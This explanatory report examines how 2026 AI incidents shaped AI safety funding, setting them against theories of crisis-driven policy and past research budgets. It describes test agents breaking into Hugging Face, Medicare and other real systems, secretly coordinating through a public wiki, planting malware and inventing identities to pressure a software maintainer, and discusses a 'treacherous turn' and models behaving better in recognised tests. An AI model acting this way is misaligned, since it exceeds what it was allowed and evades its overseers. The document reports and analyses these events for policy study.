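# How AI incidents change the funding and direction of AI safety research

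## The incidents of 2026 and who pays for AI safety research

AI safety research is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing unintended harm. Researchers test models before release, look for the causes of bad behaviour, and build ways to supervise and stop systems that act on their own. Governments, charitable donors and AI companies pay for this work, and they change what they fund in response to events. In 2026, AI systems being tested or trained entered computers without permission, and ministers, legislators and companies responded with inquiries, draft laws and money. The size and duration of such a response, and which research problems gain or lose from it, depend a good deal on what counts as an incident and what counts as safety research.

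### Incidents, safety and security

In the broad sense, an AI incident is an event in which an AI system causes harm or nearly does, or acts outside what its operators authorised. Some bodies use the term more narrowly. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), in *Name it to tame it*, counts an event as an incident only if it leads, directly or indirectly, to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. The OECD calls an event that could have done such harm a "hazard". *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) counts near misses as incidents too, in line with safety science, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025.

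The choice of definition changes how many incidents are counted. When an AI agent broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, the OECD's automated news monitor classed the event as an incident because it harmed property and an organisation's assets (*Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure*, OECD, 2026). In a British test later that month, agents targeted real people but did no harm that investigators could find. That looks more like a hazard under the OECD's wording, but it is plainly an incident under the broad definition.

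Safety also needs to be distinguished from security. Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, divide them by intent. They define safety as a system's capacity to avoid unintended harm despite uncertainty about its inputs, goals, training data or surroundings, and security as its resilience against deliberate attacks on its data, algorithms or operations. In their example, borrowed from telecommunications, the sender computes a short number called a checksum from a message and attaches it, so the receiver can detect when noise on the line has garbled the text. A checksum does not stop a forger, who can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. Stopping the forger requires a code that depends on a secret key.

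The distinction between safety and security also applies to AI. A driverless car may drive well and still be open to remote hacking, and a medical system may protect its data perfectly and still be biased. Measuring and correcting bias in a diagnostic model is therefore safety research rather than security research, since it involves no attacker. Preventing thieves from copying a trained model is security research, and success wouldn't show whether the model behaves well. But the two fields overlap, because, as *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi et al., 2024) points out, an attacker can cause the behaviour that safety work tries to prevent.

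The events of 2026 involved both safety and security. No human attacker directed the OpenAI agents that entered Hugging Face, which makes their behaviour a safety problem for OpenAI, but Hugging Face still needed security engineers to remove them from its servers. OpenAI concluded that alignment (the fit between what a system does and what its developers intend) had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May*. A funder could therefore cite the intrusion to support either safety or security research.

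Official names don't reliably show which kind of research a budget funds. Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025, but its mission still included risks "from the models themselves", according to the ministerial statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament (2025). Conversely, the *International AI Safety Report* of 2025 includes malicious use under "safety", as Lin and colleagues note.

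### What happened in 2026

The best-known case became public on 16 July. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) described an intrusion by an autonomous agent, a program built on an AI model that pursues a task over many steps without a person approving each one. The agent had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials. Hugging Face found no tampering with its public models and did not yet know whose agent it was. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, traced the attack to its own models on 20 July and announced this the next day. OpenAI (2026) explained that it had been testing how well the models could hack, with fewer safeguards than its public products have, and that the models had searched for solutions to the test.

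OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published on 26 August, gave a fuller account. From 11 July the agents had run code on dozens of Hugging Face servers, obtained limited private data, and used four accounts on other companies' services. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated the agents' behaviour with Redwood Research, a research group. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) relays the investigation's main figures: some 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them took part in the attack.

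There had been earlier signs. OpenAI dates the first unauthorised message between agents to 12 May, and one of its teams noticed some of this activity late that month. But the leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not understand what it meant. Axios put that failure in its headline, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", a term used in AI debates for an incident serious enough to alarm people but not so serious that it is too late to act.

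OpenAI's first announcement prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to begin a review of its own hacking tests on 23 July. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 runs and found six in which Claude had broken into real systems. Three organisations were affected, the earliest in April. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, attributes the breaches to a misunderstanding with an outside testing firm, which meant that the models were told they had no internet connection when they did. In the most serious case, a model took a company's credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of its working data. In another, a model put malicious software on a public download site. The software ran on 15 systems, including one at a security company, whose credentials the model then used. The third case involved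 a single company's web application. Anthropic began notifying the affected organisations on 27 July, and the first two it reached had not noticed anything.

AISI, the British government's tester of advanced models, had an incident in the same week. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of 122 runs of a hacking exercise took 19 actions against real people and organisations between 25 and 28 July. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, an agent invented several identities to press the maintainer of a public software project into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The agents had not escaped, because AISI had deliberately given them internet access. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. It disclosed the incident on 4 August, according to Cyber Daily.

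The Australian case happened before the Hugging Face attack but became public well after it. On 18 June, or early on 19 June in Canberra, an OpenAI agent assigned to research medical spending broke into the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved files that were not public. The portal holds aggregate figures, not patient histories, and OpenAI's review found no sign that the agent had reached patient records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, revealed the breach on 24 September, when *Albanese calls OpenAI agent’s Medicare breach ‘unacceptable’* (Jose and Thomas, 2026) reported that three other government health-related websites may also have been affected.

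Much of the anger in Canberra was about how long OpenAI took to report the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament, shows that OpenAI had recorded the breach internally by 12 August. OpenAI wrote to the responsible agency on 10 September, using an address meant for tip-offs from the public, and staff found the message the following afternoon. TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'* puts the gap between breach and notification at 84 days.

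Legislators and donors can react only to what they know, so any measure of their response should start from the date of disclosure. Disclosure came five days after the first intrusion at Hugging Face, about 14 weeks after the one at Medicare, and at least three months after the earliest of Anthropic's. Moody describes another case, in which OpenAI agents used an old German-language wiki as a message board in May and the public heard of it in September. The disclosures were also not independent of one another. Anthropic searched because OpenAI had published, and OpenAI found the Medicare breach in a retrospective review of what Information Age quotes as "billions" of runs. The cluster of incidents in the summer of 2026 therefore reflects how hard people were looking as well as how the systems behaved, and a simple count would mix the two.

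### Who pays

Public money goes partly to specialist institutes. The official page of Britain's AISI, *AI Security Institute*, placed it within the Cabinet Office in mid-2026 and gave its mission as equipping governments with a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. Its American counterpart, CAISI, also began as an AI Safety Institute, then became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and changed its name again in autumn 2026. The foreword to the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023) gives the release of ChatGPT, rather than an accident, as the impetus for the British institute, describing a "Sputnik moment" of surprise at how fast the technology was moving.

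In the United States, Congress funds programmes in two steps. An authorisation is a law that sets up or continues a programme, and often permits spending up to a stated sum. An appropriation is a separate law that supplies the money, normally for one fiscal year. A programme authorised at $50 million a year may receive $10 million, or nothing, so treating the authorised sum as money spent overstates the response to an incident.

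Henrys's *White House monitors OpenAI's 'rogue' AI incident as lawmakers propose 'kill switch'* describes two bills proposed by members of the House of Representatives in July 2026. One would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model that had escaped its developer's control. The other would require independent security audits of the most powerful models and create a post at the Department of Commerce to oversee AI security. Both concern powers and duties, so if they became law, the departments would still need to pay the staff from a later appropriation or existing funds. Britain does not divide the process this way. Ministers set departmental budgets, and Parliament votes the money and rarely changes the amounts.

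Philanthropy pays for much smaller organisations that are valuable partly because they are independent of the companies. METR is funded by donations and, Moody reports, accepts none from employees of the leading AI developers. It also took no payment from OpenAI for its part in the Hugging Face investigation, so in effect charitable donors paid for an outside inquiry into a company's failure.

The companies' own spending is the hardest to count. After the breach, OpenAI promised "significantly more compute resources" for monitoring its models' reasoning, along with stricter alignment requirements and more isolated test environments, and it delayed some of its largest training runs. Computing time and delays are real costs, but neither appears in a public budget, and an outsider cannot easily tell how much of them counts as research. Companies also contribute in kind, for example by giving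 AISI the permission it needs to test models with their safety filters switched off.

### Two measures of a response

A surge is a rise in funding above its earlier level after an incident. To find out how much of a surge lasts, take three figures in constant prices, that is, after correcting for inflation:

retained share = (funding now − funding before) / (peak funding − funding before)

Suppose a field received 10 units of funding a year before an incident, 60 at the peak and 25 five years later. The surge was 50, of which 15 is left, so the retained share is 0.3. A value of 1 would mean that the whole surge had survived, 0 that funding was back where it started, and a negative value that it had fallen below its earlier level. Subtracting the earlier level isolates what became of the surge. Simpler comparisons don't do this, and they can be chosen to favor or criticize the funders, since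 it is equally true that funding rose to two and a half times its earlier level and that it fell by more than half from its peak.

Inflation can distort the result considerably. If the 25 is not adjusted for inflation, and prices have risen 3 per cent a year since the peak, it buys only what 21.6 bought then, and the retained share drops to 0.23. Earlier growth can distort the result too. If the original 10 had already been growing by 10 per cent a year, it would have reached about 16 after five years without any incident, so some of what looks like a lasting surge would be ordinary growth. The measure is also erratic when the surge was small. With a starting level of 10 and a peak of 11, a routine change of 1 can move the retained share from 0 to 1.

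A retained share also means little without the number of years it covers. The incidents of 2026 do not yet have a peak or a later year to compare with it.

The second measure is each problem's share of the total before and after an incident. It helps detect displacement, which occurs when one problem loses money or researchers because another has become the priority. For example, if total funding rises from 20 to 50 after a break-in by AI agents while funding for bias research falls from 8 to 6, bias research's share drops from 40 per cent to 12 per cent. If its funding rises from 8 to 9 instead, its share still falls, to 18 per cent, but it loses no money. The share therefore has to be read alongside the amount, and even when both fall, the cause still has to be established.

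Problem shares also depend on how projects are labelled. A laboratory that studies why agents cheat on tests could describe the same project as alignment one year and as cyber security the next, which would change the shares without any change in the research. Lin and colleagues want the two terms kept separate partly because of how funding agencies and foundations allocate money.

### Why a rise after an incident may have another cause

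Even a well-measured rise in funding after an incident does not show that the incident caused it. This mistake is easy to make with government money, because budgets arrive on fixed dates regardless of recent events. On 24 October 2026 the British government announced new funds for AISI and for a national AI Biosecurity Lab. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* presented the news alongside the incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which is reasonable context, but the annual budget was due four days later anyway. Two days before the announcement, governments and companies had also taken websites offline after AI models found critical flaws in PHP, a widely used programming language, so the incidents at the two companies were not the only recent cause for alarm. None of the summer's incidents involved biology, so they are a weak explanation for the laboratory.

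Plans can also predate the incident that seems to have inspired them. Henrys reports that Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, had proposed compulsory testing of the most powerful models by the National Security Agency before OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. The two House bills came days after the disclosure. They could have been a rapid reaction, but that is very little time to draft a law from scratch. In Australia, Information Age reports that the Medicare breach gave the government "more fuel" for an AI safety law in 2027, which suggests that the government was already pursuing one.

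Some responses are much easier to attribute to an incident. Australia set up a task force to investigate the Medicare breach. Anthropic started its review two days after OpenAI's announcement, cited that announcement as the reason, and searched for the same kind of event. The reasons for funding are seldom this clear. When OpenAI tightened its safeguards in August, it cited the incident and, "separately", the capabilities of Astra, a model it was about to release. Its account does not show how much of the new spending was due to each.

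An incident may still affect a plan that predates it. Warner had made his proposal before the disclosure, and afterwards he cited the breach as "precisely why" government testing was necessary. An incident may lead officials to increase funding they had already planned, provide it a year earlier, or spare it from a cut. Detecting such an effect requires a comparison with the plans made before the news broke, or with a similar programme that the incident did not affect.

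## Theories of how a crisis changes public spending and attention

To judge how an incident changed a budget, one needs some idea of how budgets usually change after a shock. Political scientists and economists have proposed several theories since the 1970s, mostly by studying wars, recessions, pollution and natural disasters in the United States. They disagree about how long the effects last. Few of them wrote about research funding, so predictions about it have to come from the mechanisms they describe.

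### Why attention fades

In *Up and down with ecology* (1972), the economist Anthony Downs argued that the American public rarely keeps its attention on one domestic problem for long, even if the problem is serious and unsolved. He called this pattern the issue-attention cycle and divided it into five stages. In the pre-problem stage, conditions are bad and some experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed. Alarmed discovery follows, often after a dramatic series of events, and people are enthusiastic about how quickly society can solve the problem. In the third stage, they realise what a solution would require, including sacrifices from groups that benefit from current conditions. In the fourth, interest declines as people become discouraged, feel threatened or get bored, and by then another problem has usually reached the discovery stage. In the final, post-problem stage, the issue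 gets little attention apart from occasional revivals.

Downs thought problems were most likely to follow this course if they harm only a minority, arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and are not exciting in themselves, or have stopped being so. The AI incidents of 2026 fit the first two conditions fairly well, since they harmed a handful of organisations while millions of people use the same companies' products. They do not yet fit the third, because agents that secretly coordinate a break-in are still a novelty, but that may change by the tenth such case.

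Downs expected only a partial decline. He wrote that the agencies and programmes created during the period of alarm "almost always persist", and that a problem which has been through the cycle gets more attention on average than one the public has yet to discover. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, set up for President Johnson's War on Poverty, which still existed in 1972. But a new agency replaced the office in 1975 and Congress abolished that agency in 1981, although Head Start, a preschool programme that the office had launched, outlived both.

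### Why proposals have to exist beforehand

The political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* tries to explain why governments take up some ideas and ignore others. It divides policymaking into three streams (summarised in *During Disaster*, DeLeo, Taylor and colleagues, 2021). The problem stream contains the issues competing for officials' attention, the policy stream contains proposals that specialists have worked out, and the politics stream contains the party balance, the demands of interest groups and the national mood. The streams run largely independently, but they meet during short periods called policy windows, when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and political will coincide.

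A disaster mainly affects the problem stream and does not by itself produce a policy or change who holds office. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) point out that attention tends to move on before anyone can devise a solution from scratch, so the solution usually has to exist before the problem becomes prominent. In Kingdon's account, most policy windows close before anyone can use them. A laboratory that already has a costed plan for monitoring AI agents can ask for money in the week of a breach, while ministers are still paying attention.

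### Which events focus attention

Kingdon used the term "focusing event" loosely, for anything from a disaster to a powerful symbol or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, another political scientist, narrowed the term so that researchers could measure such events. In his 1997 definition, which DeLeo and colleagues quote, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare, causes harm or reveals the possibility of greater future harm, and concentrates that harm on a particular place or community. Policymakers and the public also learn of it "virtually simultaneously". Birkland wrote "potential" because nobody can tell in advance how much attention an event will attract.

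The definition of a focusing event excludes some very large crises. DeLeo and colleagues argue that COVID-19 does not meet it because the pandemic was not sudden, unexpected by experts, or confined to one area, although it profoundly affected the agendas of Congress and the media. They distinguish focusing events from indicators, the statistics that make a slow problem visible, but accept that indicators that accumulate quickly can have much the same effect as a sudden event.

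The break-in at Hugging Face satisfies most of Birkland's conditions. The Medicare breach fits them less well, because the Australian agency knew of it nearly two weeks before the public did. Officials or companies that learn of a failure first have time to settle on an explanation before their critics know about it.

Attention alone does not produce organised pressure. Birkland (1998), in *Focusing Events, Mobilization, and Agenda Setting*, examined natural disasters and industrial accidents and found that most focusing events changed which issues dominated the agenda in their field. Groups sometimes mobilised, and they often tried to widen the debate or contain it. The response depended on the kind of event and on who already worked on the problem. Birkland's book *After Disaster* gives the fullest comparison, covering earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. Earthquakes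 and hurricanes both destroy houses, but seismologists and engineers formed an organised community that could use an earthquake to press for research and safer building, while few comparable advocates worked on hurricanes. Oil spills set environmental groups against an industry. After nuclear accidents, two established camps had already prepared their arguments.

AI safety has features of both the earthquake and the nuclear cases. Research groups and specialist charities existed well before 2026 and could testify at short notice, but so could companies with much to lose from regulation. When an issue is this contested, more attention may produce no change. DeLeo and colleagues give the example of school shootings in the United States, after which rival campaigners fill the debate with their own definitions of the problem to keep others off the agenda. But they also cite the *Exxon Valdez*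 oil spill, which broke a long deadlock in Congress and led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. Birkland is more hopeful than Downs and holds that an event can cause lasting institutional change.

### Jumps, plateaus and ratchets

*Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics* (Baumgartner and Jones, 2000) describes American policymaking as long periods of stability interrupted by sudden, dramatic change. Its theory, known as punctuated equilibrium, attributes the stability to negative feedback, which counteracts disturbances. For example, an agency that asks for a large increase meets resistance from every other agency that wants the same money, and ends up with roughly what it had last year. Sudden change comes from positive feedback, which magnifies a disturbance. When one committee holds a hearing, newspapers report it, rival committees want hearings of their own, and each round of coverage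 gives politicians another reason to act. This creates new agencies and programmes with staff, clients and a line in the budget. Negative feedback then protects the new level of spending, so the theory predicts a plateau after the jump.

The economist Robert Higgs reached a related conclusion in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987), a history of how the US federal government grew. He argued that in a war or depression, people demand action and the government takes on new powers and spends more. When the crisis ends, it gives up only part of this expansion, because officials and beneficiaries defend their gains and citizens get used to the larger government. The next crisis therefore starts from a higher base, a pattern economists call the ratchet effect. Higgs disapproved of this process, and the scope of government authority concerned him at least as much as spending. By his standard, a permanent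 power to inspect AI models would count as lasting growth in government even if the inspectors' budget later returned to its original level.

An early test of these ideas, Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985), used changes to organisations instead of budgets. It covered 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 on which the US federal government created, replaced or abolished one of its own bodies. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade. Where Peters and Hogwood could compare the periods before and after the peak, they reported 66 per cent more activity afterwards on average. They concluded that activity falls after the peak but does not return to its earlier low level. This agrees with Downs's remark about persistence and, loosely, with Higgs.

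The result is weaker than it looks from the headline figure. The comparison covers only five policy areas, and one of them, education, peaked in the last decade of the data, so it has no later period to compare. The decades also differ in length, as the "1930s" cover less than seven years and the "1970s" cover twelve and a half. Dividing the published counts by the years they cover removes the rise in transport, which goes from about 2.2 changes a year before its peak to 1.8 after it. Welfare still roughly doubles. Defence more than doubles, but the Cold War gave the US government a separate reason to keep reorganising its armed forces.

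Peters and Hogwood avoided budgets because spending often changes through inertia, without any politician paying attention, so their evidence is of little use for explaining changes in funding. It does show how a response can survive in altered form. After a burst of new organisations, a larger share of later activity was what they call succession, in which one body replaces another that dealt with a similar problem. In commerce, successions rose from 38 per cent of all changes in the 1930s to 76 per cent in the 1940s. The renaming of the AI institutes in Britain and the United States at least closely resembles succession, but counting organisations would not reveal any change in their research.

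### How blame leads to a remedy

These accounts do little to explain which problem gets the money. The political scientist Deborah Stone gave part of the answer in 1989 with her work on causal stories, which are people's explanations of how a harm came about and who is responsible. She sorted these stories by whether the action behind the harm was purposeful and whether anyone intended the consequences. In a story of accident, nobody guided the action or intended the result. In a story of inadvertence, which includes carelessness and neglect, someone acted on purpose but did not intend the harm. In a story of deliberate wrongdoing, someone acted on purpose and intended the harm. Stone also included mechanical causes, in which a person carries out their will through machines or through other people who follow orders.

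Each story suggests a different remedy. After an accident, governments typically pay for relief and repair, and perhaps for research to predict the next one. A story of negligence suggests standards, inspections and liability, while one of deliberate harm suggests punishment and defence. The people involved know this, so they compete over which story is accepted. DeLeo and colleagues, drawing on Stone, observe that those responsible for a problem can shift the blame from human failure to chance by presenting the event as unforeseeable.

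A break-in by AI agents can fit any of the three stories. If nobody could have predicted the agents' behaviour, the natural response is basic research into how models come to pursue goals their developers did not choose. If a company weakened its safeguards and missed the warnings, the response is auditing and better containment, preferably at the company's expense. If a criminal directed the agents, the money should go to cyber defence. Stone classed machines that run amok as accidents, which would leave a developer with little blame. Her scheme has no obvious category for the view, common among alignment researchers, that the system itself might be pursuing an aim. A later section covers the stories people told about the 2026 incidents.

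### What follows for research funding

Most of these theories imply that the harm an incident causes is a poor guide to the size of the response. If Baumgartner and Jones are right, most incidents will barely change budgets and a few will change them enormously, depending on whether positive feedback amplifies the response. Birkland's work suggests that a sudden, concentrated event will have more effect than a larger but gradual one, especially when an organised group is ready to use it. Kingdon's account also implies an upper limit on the response, because a field can absorb only as much money as it has people and credible projects to spend it on.

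The theories disagree most clearly about how long an increase in funding lasts. In the earlier example, an incident raises a field's funding from 10 units a year to 60. On a strict reading of Downs, funding drifts back towards 10 as attention fades, although surviving programmes keep it somewhat higher. Higgs would expect it to fall and then settle, perhaps at 25. Baumgartner and Jones would expect it to stay much nearer 60 until the next jump. These figures are illustrative because the theories don't include numerical predictions.

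A single later measurement may not distinguish the theories, because funding of 25 after five years is compatible with both a ratchet that has settled and a decline that is still under way. If funding then fell to 15 and later to 12, the retained share would drop from 0.3 to 0.04, which would support Downs. Funding that stayed around 25 would support Higgs. New incidents every few months would keep funding high under any of the theories, so persistently high funding is good evidence for a ratchet or a plateau only once the incidents have stopped.

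Part of the disagreement is also about what to measure. Downs wrote mainly about public attention, Higgs about government authority, and Baumgartner and Jones about policy. All three theories are consistent with a case in which newspapers lose interest in AI agents while a testing institute keeps its staff and an inspection law stays in force.

Stone's work suggests that after a crisis money goes to whatever is blamed for it, Kingdon's that it goes to proposals that already exist, and Birkland's that it goes to groups that are already organised. These theories can predict different outcomes. For example, an inquiry might conclude that nobody understands why a model broke its instructions, while the only proposal ready to fund is for better firewalls. DeLeo and colleagues note that laws passed after a disaster often just put more money into existing programmes, with no assessment of whether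 those programmes work. This suggests that established work on testing and security is more likely to gain from an incident than a research question nobody had previously funded, even if the incident revealed that question.

### The hope for a warning shot

Some people who worry about advanced AI draw a more optimistic conclusion from the history of disasters. They accept that governments will not act on an abstract danger, but they expect a warning shot to change that. Set out in full, the argument needs four premises:

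1. An incident serious enough to alarm people will happen while there is still time to prevent something worse.
2. Policymakers and the public will notice it and know that AI was the cause.
3. They will draw the right lesson from it.
4. Workable proposals will be ready, and politicians will adopt them before attention moves on.

If all four hold, adequate policy follows. Elmore (2025), in *The myth of AI "warning shots" as cavalry*, calls this a fantasy of easy support. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, objects partly on moral grounds, because she refuses to hope for the disasters she is trying to prevent. She also thinks that people who see a small disaster will not simply realise that the advocates were right and do as they suggest. A reply on the Effective Altruism Forum largely agreed with her and proposed hoping instead for "windows of opportunity", moments when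 the public and policymakers are unusually attentive for whatever reason. This avoids the discomfort of hoping for a disaster and returns the argument to Kingdon's theory.

Sources also differ on what counts as "adequate". *Warning shots for AI existential risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, tries to estimate the chance of a successful warning shot from a position of support for an immediate halt to more capable general AI, which is the position of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, is interested in binding and durable international rules but declines to prejudge what good rules would be. A treaty that required testing would be a major success by Chatham House's standard but possibly a failure by the post's.

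The argument also depends on all four premises holding. To take an invented figure, if each had a 70 per cent chance of holding given the ones before it, the chance of all four holding would be only 24 per cent. Someone can therefore find every step plausible and still be wrong to rely on the whole argument.

### Whether an incident comes in time

Early arguments about AI risk often assumed that systems would seem fine until they were beyond control, with no useful warning. *Preparing for a warning shot* holds that this assumption now looks weaker, partly because AI abilities have turned out to be uneven, so a system may be able to attempt something harmful but not to finish it. In *The Leeroy Jenkins principle*, the blogger titotal (2024) made a similar argument, labeled as speculation, that flawed and badly trained systems deserve more attention than they get because their attacks are the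 ones that fail and so serve as warnings.

An AI system that could tell when a harmful action was likely to fail could behave well until it was strong enough to succeed. This possibility, called the "treacherous turn", is the main reason to doubt that the most dangerous systems will show warning signs first. In *Against Wake-Up Calls*, the AI policy writer Anton Leicht argues that warnings may also be absent when people misuse AI, because better safeguards may stop amateurs and leave only determined, well-resourced groups able to get round them. The small harms that might have served as warnings would then never occur, and the first visible harm could be very large. He adds that some effects, such as job losses, may arrive too gradually to count as an event.

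Leicht's filter does not cover the way the 2026 incidents happened. In the Hugging Face incident, no outsider had to defeat the safeguards, because OpenAI had reduced them for a test. The incidents also show that AI systems can misbehave in public before anything catastrophic has happened, so a weak form of the premise is true. It is harder to establish that such warnings come "in time", because nobody can observe how much time remains. It would help to know whether the harm from successive incidents rises in small steps or large jumps, and whether models behave better in tests they can recognise than in tests they cannot. If models do behave better in tests they recognise, a period without incidents would be less reassuring.

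### Whether people notice it and blame AI

Leicht argues that near misses are useful in presentations but attract little press coverage. Even a real catastrophe might not be recognised as an AI problem. A large cyberattack planned with AI would look much like any other, because networks would fail and ransom demands would arrive long before anyone asked what tools the attackers had used. The origin of an engineered disease might be disputed for years. Governments would respond to what they could see, by hardening networks or buying vaccines, and political attention would fade before investigators had identified the role of AI. He therefore wants policy organisations to invest in tracing harms back to AI quickly.

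The WannaCry ransomware attack, a case Chatham House describes, partly supports Leicht's view. In May 2017 WannaCry infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day. It encrypted files at over a third of the trusts in Britain's National Health Service, which lost £92 million. News coverage at the time had little information about the source, and governments formally blamed a group linked to North Korea only later. Britain still reformed its handling of cyber emergencies, so a response did not have to wait until the culprit was identified. But the reform dealt with cyber emergencies in general, and Leicht expects that kind of response to miss the AI component.

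People noticed more quickly in July 2026. OpenAI named its own models within days, and members of Congress had bills out within the month, although the known damage was limited. That counts against the idea that only catastrophes attract politicians' attention. It is less clear whether the public paid attention, which polls could measure. One could test the premise more generally by comparing, across many incidents, how long investigators take to identify AI's role with how long news coverage takes to subside. Leicht has in mind the incidents where coverage subsides first. The comparison would have to allow for incidents in which nobody ever identifies AI's role, since they cannot appear in the data.

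### Whether people draw the right lesson

In a comment on Sydney, the erratic persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023, the essayist Gwern wrote that a warning shot is "a conclusion, not a fact or observation". The same incident can look like a warning to one person and a minor bug that the company can easily patch to another. Elmore's position also implies that advocates must explain the danger before an incident if they want people to recognise it afterwards.

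Leicht's example of a misread warning is the Maginot Line. France took German rearmament seriously in the 1930s but built fortifications suited to the previous war. In 1940 the German army went around them through the Ardennes. Leicht thinks policymakers could make a similar mistake with AI. A faked video that moved the stock market might make headlines before any larger danger did, and governments would then write rules about faked videos. If job losses came first, ministers would consult unions and employers, and the people who now work on AI safety would have little influence.

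Accident investigations have made other technologies safer, but AI incidents may be much harder to learn from. *Will there be warning shots?*, a page on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, gives the example of the fire that killed the crew of Apollo 1. NASA's engineers worked out exactly what had gone wrong, and six of the seven later missions sent to land on the Moon succeeded. Aviation investigators have had similar success with crashes. But engineers understood rockets and aircraft in detail, while AI developers often cannot say why a model did something unexpected. The page concludes that the answer to its title question is "maybe" and advises preparing now.

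Chatham House argues that agreement about causes is one of the things that separate productive crises from wasted ones. In the financial crisis of 2007–08, officials understood how failure at one bank spread to others, and the reforms that followed included the Dodd-Frank Act in the United States and the Basel III rules on bank capital. COVID-19 killed more than seven million people by the official count, but its origin is disputed, expertise became politicised, and key guidance in the resulting Pandemic Agreement is missing or non-binding. The comparison is suggestive, but it covers only three cases in depth and they differ in several ways, so it cannot show which difference mattered.

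A fair test also must not assume in advance which lesson is right. One option is to check whether specialists who disagreed beforehand converge on an explanation after examining the same logs. Another is to compare the cause given in a technical investigation with the cause given in the law or budget that cites it. This comparison would show that the lesson had changed if, for example, investigators found an alignment failure but the resulting programme paid only for network security.

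### Whether workable proposals are ready

Even defenders of crisis-driven reform mostly emphasize preparation. Chatham House concludes that crises speed up existing mechanisms and rarely create new ones. Central banks, finance ministries and the G20 all existed before the 2008 financial crisis. After Chernobyl in 1986, governments could negotiate binding conventions on nuclear accidents through the International Atomic Energy Agency, despite the Cold War. The agency also existed in 1979, but the accident at Three Mile Island, which was milder and sent no fallout across a border, led to no such treaty, so having an institution ready was not enough. For AI, Chatham House recommends investing in safety institutes, technical exchanges between countries and agreements negotiated in advance, so that governments can activate them when a crisis comes.

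The critics mostly accept this but doubt that anyone is doing it. *Preparing for a warning shot* claims that almost nobody is working out in advance what to do, especially for incidents whose meaning is ambiguous. Leicht criticizes advocates who, when told that their proposal is politically impossible, reply that a wake-up call will soon make it possible, and so never adapt it. At least some plans existed by 2026, such as Senator Warner's scheme for testing by the National Security Agency. It is useful to check whether any such plan would have prevented or shortened the incident that its sponsors cite, and whether it was written before that incident.

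Funding AI safety research is easier than regulating AI. A law that requires companies to supervise their AI agents reliably is workable only if somebody knows how to do it, while a grant to find out how needs only a team and a plan. A warning shot that comes too early for good rules could therefore still lead to funding for the work that later rules will depend on. Because it is easier, funding research also appeals to a government that wants to be seen to act but has no agreed policy. Extra funding alone would not satisfy those who want AI development to stop.

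There is also disagreement about whether later incidents can bring good policy if the first one fails to. Suppose each incident independently had the 24 per cent chance worked out above. Four incidents would then give a 67 per cent chance that at least one succeeded, so the optimists could still be right after several failures. Leicht denies that the chances are independent. He believes that the first shock matters most, because by the time later and more relevant incidents occur, the parties have taken their positions and the drafts are already written. DeLeo and colleagues cite work by Kristin O'Donovan, which found that accumulated experience opens policy windows and that single events tend not to. O'Donovan studied floods and similar disasters, which recur in recognisable form, and AI incidents may not. The run of disclosures between July and September 2026 offers a way to compare the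 two views. It would support accumulation if the later disclosures moved legislators who had ignored the Hugging Face break-in, and Leicht's view if each party merely cited them for the position it took in July.

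## Research budgets after disasters in other fields

American funding for research on biological weapons, energy, oil spills and pandemics grew after a shock in each field, and enough time has passed to see how much of the growth lasted in the first three. Biodefence kept most of its new money for more than ten years, while energy research lost nearly all of its gain. Oil-spill research falls somewhere in between, and the result varies by funding source. Together, these budgets include examples of nearly every outcome that the theories of persistence predict.

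### Biodefence after the anthrax letters

In September and October 2001, someone posted anthrax spores to American journalists and two senators, and five people died. Until then the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, had spent little on defence against biological attack. Its National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), which did nearly all of this work, spent $33 million on it in fiscal 2000 and $42 million in fiscal 2001, according to NIAID's *Open Letter in Science Regarding NIH Biodefense Funding* (2005). Fiscal 2001 ended on 30 September 2001, so it was the last budget year before the response.

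NIAID's spending then rose to $187 million in 2002, $1,162 million in 2003 and $1,600 million in 2004. The 2003 figure excludes $371 million for buildings, which NIH moved into research the following year. That move accounts for most of the apparent growth between 2003 and 2004.

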